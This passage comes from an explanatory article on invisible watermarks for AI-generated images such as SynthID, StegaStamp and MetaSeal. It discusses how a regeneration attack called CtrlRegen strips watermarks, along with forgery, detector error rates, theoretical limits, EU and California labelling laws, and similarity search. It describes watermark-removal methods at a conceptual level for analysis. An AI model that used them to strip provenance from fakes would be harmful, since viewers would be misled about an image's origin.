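Hui and colleagues don't state which starting point they used for CtrlRegen, but it may have been clean noise. Their detection rates for older marks, 15% for Tree-Ring and 9% for SSL, are close to the 12% and 6% that Liu and colleagues measured from clean noise. If it was clean noise, the control signals carried enough of the watermark for the detector to find it in about three quarters of the RAR pictures or more, at least for the hard and soft versions.

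## What does the result mean for tracing AI-generated images?

Several large AI companies now use invisible watermarks to label the images their models generate. The largest known system is Google's SynthID, which Google has put on more than 180 billion images and videos since 2023, according to Constantin (2026) in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*. The count was 10 billion items in May 2025, according to PPC Land's *Explaining SynthID*. On October 7, 2026, Google opened a free website where anyone can check a file for the watermark. The site also covers tools from industry partners, according to Kohli (2026) in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. Constantin lists these partners as OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, with Apple to follow.

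The other main system is C2PA, a standard for attaching a signed record to a file. The software that makes a picture computes a hash, a short code that depends on the file's contents, and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the record belongs to the picture. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) note in *SynthID-Image* that people often strip this record by accident and can trivially remove it on purpose. CtrlRegen produces a new file with new pixels, so the record doesn't carry over. Copying the old record into the new file wouldn't help, because the hash would no longer match.

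### Does SynthID survive regeneration?

Liu and colleagues did not test SynthID. *Beyond Generation* (2026), a paper on detecting deepfake faces, cites controllable regeneration as a threat to watermarks similar to SynthID, but this claim is extrapolated from other watermarks.

SynthID-Image is a post-hoc watermark with a trained encoder and decoder, like StegaStamp. Gowal and colleagues, who built it at Google DeepMind, list regeneration with diffusion models among the attacks they expect, but the defence they describe is narrower. They tested the system and ensured its robustness against "off-the-shelf weak re-generation attack models", such as variational autoencoders, which compress and rebuild a picture without the long denoising process that CtrlRegen uses.

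SynthID's developers consider perfect security impossible. They mainly aim to make attacks too expensive to run at scale for people without access to the system's internals. CtrlRegen makes that goal harder to achieve because it is fast and never queries the detector. If it works on SynthID, the cost of computing won't deter many people.

*Beyond Generation* also cites a finding that even basic image alterations can weaken SynthID's signal. In *MARKNULL*, Cao and colleagues attacked 20 SynthID-marked pictures from Google's Imagen 3 generator and asked Google's Gemini app whether it still found the mark. SynthID withstood one attack but failed against stronger ones. The sample is so small that even if an attack succeeded on all 20 pictures, its true success rate could be as low as 86% (at 95% confidence). The app's answers are also an imprecise measure, because Gemini checks for the watermark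 and then adds "its own reasoning", according to Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*. The test is evidence that determined attackers can remove SynthID, but it doesn't give a reliable removal rate.

### What a detector's answer proves

Suppose a generator marks 1,000 pictures with StegaStamp, and people run 50 of them through CtrlRegen to hide their origin before posting them. Based on Liu and colleagues' figures, the detector would still find about 95% of the 1,000 pictures. That includes all 950 untouched pictures, but only 1% of the 50 that were run through CtrlRegen.

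At the same threshold, the detector also flags 1% of pictures that never had a watermark. A "no watermark" result therefore doesn't help distinguish stripped fakes from ordinary photographs, because 99% of each get that result. An AI-generated picture may also lack the mark because it comes from a company that uses a different watermark, or from an open model that someone runs at home without one. The detector can also fail. According to Constantin, Reuters found in July 2026 that Meta's own checker missed Meta's AI pictures after they were cropped.

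Gowal and colleagues propose a decision rule that allows a third answer, "uncertain". The detector gives each picture a score and compares it with the scores of pictures whose status is known. For the hypothesis that the picture is unmarked, it computes

p₀ = (1 + number of unmarked reference pictures scoring at least as high) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of unmarked reference pictures. A small p₀ means that few unmarked pictures score so high, which is evidence of a mark. A second value, computed from marked reference pictures, tests the opposite hypothesis, and the detector abstains if the two don't settle the matter. The error rates hold only for pictures that resemble the reference set. If that set contains no regenerated pictures, a stripped picture can get a confident "not watermarked".

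Finding a watermark is stronger evidence than not finding one. Simons (2026) writes in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that a detected mark "almost guarantees" that AI generated the file. Two weeks later, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, reported that Google's tool had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. Google updated the tool. The denials don't prove that the images were real, but the case shows why a positive result needs a second source. The label "made or edited" also doesn't distinguish an invented scene from a real photograph that someone retouched with AI.

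#### Forged marks

A detected watermark is also poor evidence of a picture's origin if outsiders can forge it. An attacker might copy a watermark from one picture to another, or slightly alter an unmarked picture until the detector finds a mark. *MetaSeal* (Zhou, Ding and colleagues, 2025) presents a watermark designed to resist such forgery. The method summarises what a picture shows, signs the summary with a private key, turns the signature into a pattern like a QR code, and hides that pattern in the picture. Anyone can extract the pattern and verify the signature with the public key. If an attacker copies the signature to a picture of a different scene, verification fails because the signature doesn't match the new content.

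MetaSeal tolerates some ordinary compression but not regeneration. Its verification failed after the older attack by Zhao and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues accept this because they think a detector that accepts more altered versions of a picture is easier to fool with a forgery. They consider forgery a greater danger than removal, since a forged mark can make an innocent company look like the source of a harmful picture, while a removed mark only leaves the source unknown.

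That ranking makes sense for the company or artist whose reputation is at risk, but less so for a viewer who mistakes a fake image whose watermark has been removed for a photograph. Zhou and colleagues also assume that removing a watermark usually damages the image, and CtrlRegen weakens that assumption.

### Is a removable watermark still useful?

Watermarks can still be useful in practice because most files are never attacked. Gowal and colleagues expect their value against misinformation to come from consistent use, with each company marking everything its models produce using one scheme, or as few as possible. Platforms could then label most AI pictures automatically, and developers could keep them out of training data. In Scientific American's *Tech Companies’ New Favorite Solution for the AI Content Crisis Isn’t Enough*, the computer scientist Florian Kerschbaum calls watermarking "one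 of the few technical alternatives that we have available", but warns that nobody can predict how reliable it will become.

Ziv (2026), in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*, worries that such tools create false confidence in content marked as genuine. CtrlRegen suggests that people could also place false confidence in pictures without a mark. The more consistently companies mark ordinary AI pictures, the more natural it becomes to trust an unmarked one, even if it is a fake whose mark was removed.

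The StegaStamp example supports both positions, because they concern different groups of pictures. A 95% detection rate is useful for labelling a feed or estimating how much of it is synthetic, and watermarks serve these purposes well even if CtrlRegen works on all of them. For a court or a newsroom examining one suspicious picture, the 1% is the relevant figure.

### What makes a robustness claim testable?

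Calling a watermark "robust" means little unless the reader knows which attacks the testers ran and how strong they were, how much damage to the picture they allowed, how often the detector raises false alarms, and what the attacker knew. Two published results show how much robustness depends on these conditions. SynthID-O is the version of SynthID-Image that Google offers to partners.

| | Liu and colleagues: StegaStamp | Gowal and colleagues: SynthID-O |
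|---|---|---|
| Attack | CtrlRegen from clean noise | 30 ordinary changes at random strengths |
| Damage to the picture | PSNR of 19.1 decibels | Quality still reasonable and meaning intact, as judged by people |
| False positive rate | 1% | 0.1%, averaged over the changes at full strength |
| Attacker's knowledge | The marked picture only | No deliberate attacker |
| Pictures | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Marked pictures detected | 1% | 99.98% |

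A watermark's score against ordinary edits doesn't show whether it will survive regeneration. StegaStamp scored 100% against added noise and against quality loss such as compression in Gowal and colleagues' tests, but CtrlRegen still removed it. Their published scores for SynthID-O cover changes to colour, noise, overlays, quality and geometry, and combinations of these, but not regeneration.

Gowal and colleagues argue that a test should use the same threshold for every attack, because a deployed detector has only one. Many tests instead choose a new threshold for each attack, which makes a watermark look stronger than it is. They also found automatic quality scores unreliable, because two watermarks that scored well did poorly when people looked for visible flaws. The automatic scores for CtrlRegen's output may also be unreliable.

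### Could any watermark be impossible to remove?

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, argued that no watermark can withstand every attack that preserves the quality of the output. Their attacker needs one tool that makes small random changes to a picture and another that judges whether the result is still a good response to the original prompt. The attacker changes the picture repeatedly and keeps only the versions that pass, which produces a random walk through the set of acceptable pictures. If the walk can reach the whole set and spreads through it quickly, the final picture is almost independent of the one it started from. The watermark's secret key plays no part in the walk, so the detector flags the final picture about as rarely as it flags any unmarked picture.

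The argument assumes a reliable judge of quality and a walk that spreads quickly. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada et al., 2025) tested both assumptions on text. Traces of the original remained after hundreds of edits, and the automatic judges made many mistakes. The attack removed the watermark 26% of the time, or 10% when people checked the quality. These results show that the attack is difficult to carry out on text, but they don't disprove the theorem and provide little evidence about images.

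The theorem also applies a looser standard than CtrlRegen has to meet. In the theorem, a picture is good if it suits the prompt, so any good picture of an astronaut on a horse will do. Someone using CtrlRegen wants to keep the particular astronaut and horse in the original. The attack therefore has to preserve information about the original, which could include the watermark.

Jeon, Lee and Lim (2026), in *On the Information-Theoretic Limits of Latent-Space Watermarking Through Pretrained Generators*, include such a limit on how far the picture may change. They study watermarks that enter through a generator's latent and leave the statistics of its output unchanged. The amount of message per sample, R, has to satisfy

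R ≤ I(V; X) − I(V; S)

Here V is the code that carries the message, X is the released picture, and S is the content it has to show. I(V; X) measures how much the picture reveals about the code, and I(V; S) is the part of that used to match the content. For a fixed attack, the same theory applies with the regenerated picture Y in place of X. An attacker who sees only the released picture can't add information about the code, so I(V; Y) is never larger than I(V; X), and it is zero only if Y is independent of the code.

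For a simplified model with one bell-curve variable, Jeon and colleagues calculate how the capacity shrinks when an attacker regenerates a sample repeatedly, and how many rounds a message of a given size can survive. A standard formula illustrates the pattern. Two such variables with correlation ρ share −½ log₂(1 − ρ²) bits of information. If each round leaves a correlation of 0.9 with the previous version, 1.2 bits per number remain after one round and 0.09 after ten. But the latent of a 512-by-512 picture in Stable Diffusion has 16,384 numbers. If all of them behaved this way independently, the picture could still carry about 1,500 bits after ten rounds.

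Real images are messier than the calculation assumes, and these attacks use the generator that made the image, while CtrlRegen uses its own. Still, the calculation is consistent with the survival of Gaussian Shading, which spreads its message over the whole latent.

### What the law asks for

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to mark AI output in a machine-readable way. Their methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account costs and the state of the art. Goedecke (2026), in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, wrote that enforcement would start in August 2026. A code of practice is meant to supply the details. Its first draft, from December 2025, called for providers to combine several marking techniques.

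California's AI Transparency Act, also from 2024, covers generators with more than a million monthly users. It requires a hidden disclosure that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent it is technically feasible". Providers must also offer a free detection tool. A 2025 amendment moved the start date to August 2, 2026.

Neither law specifies an attack, a false positive rate or a permitted level of image damage in these passages, so neither sets a standard that a laboratory could test directly. StegaStamp is plainly not "extraordinarily difficult to remove", judging by Liu and colleagues' evidence. A company using it would not necessarily break the law, though, because both laws require only what is feasible. The legal question is therefore how StegaStamp compares with the alternatives. BitMark and Gaussian Shading did better in later tests of CtrlRegen+, but a company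 can use them only with suitable generators, and nobody has shown that they survive regeneration from clean noise.

Free public detection tools also let an attacker check whether removal worked. Gowal and colleagues suggest limiting how many queries a detector accepts, which would slow repeated trials but wouldn't stop someone who needs to check only one picture.

### Tracing a picture without its watermark

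A provider can store an embedding of each image its models generate and later search the collection for close matches to a suspicious file. Gowal and colleagues explored this for SynthID and see it as a complement to watermarking, because similarity search tends to produce more false matches, while watermark detection tends to miss more generated images. A provider can also require both a valid watermark and a match in its records, which makes forgery harder.

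Regeneration should be less of a problem for similarity search, because CtrlRegen tries to preserve the content and outlines that the search compares. This is an inference from the design, since Gowal and colleagues give no search results for regenerated pictures.

Scale is the main difficulty. Even if comparing two unrelated pictures gave a false match only once in a billion times, searching 180 billion records would return about 180 false matches for every query. Storage costs also grow, so Gowal and colleagues expect providers to keep embeddings only for a limited time. Pictures from open models that people run on their own computers would have no record.

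The public can do something similar with a reverse image search, which Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* recommends along with checking the original file's metadata. An earlier copy found this way might still have the watermark that the redrawn one lost.

Detectors that look for signs of AI generation need no mark or record. Gowal and colleagues consider them generally less reliable than watermarks, and expect this kind of tracing to get harder as generators improve. CtrlRegen produces all its pictures with Stable Diffusion, so a detector trained on that model's output might flag them. It might also flag a real photograph that someone had put through CtrlRegen, perhaps to remove a photographer's watermark. Detecting that a diffusion model produced the pixels would therefore not show whether the scene ever existed.
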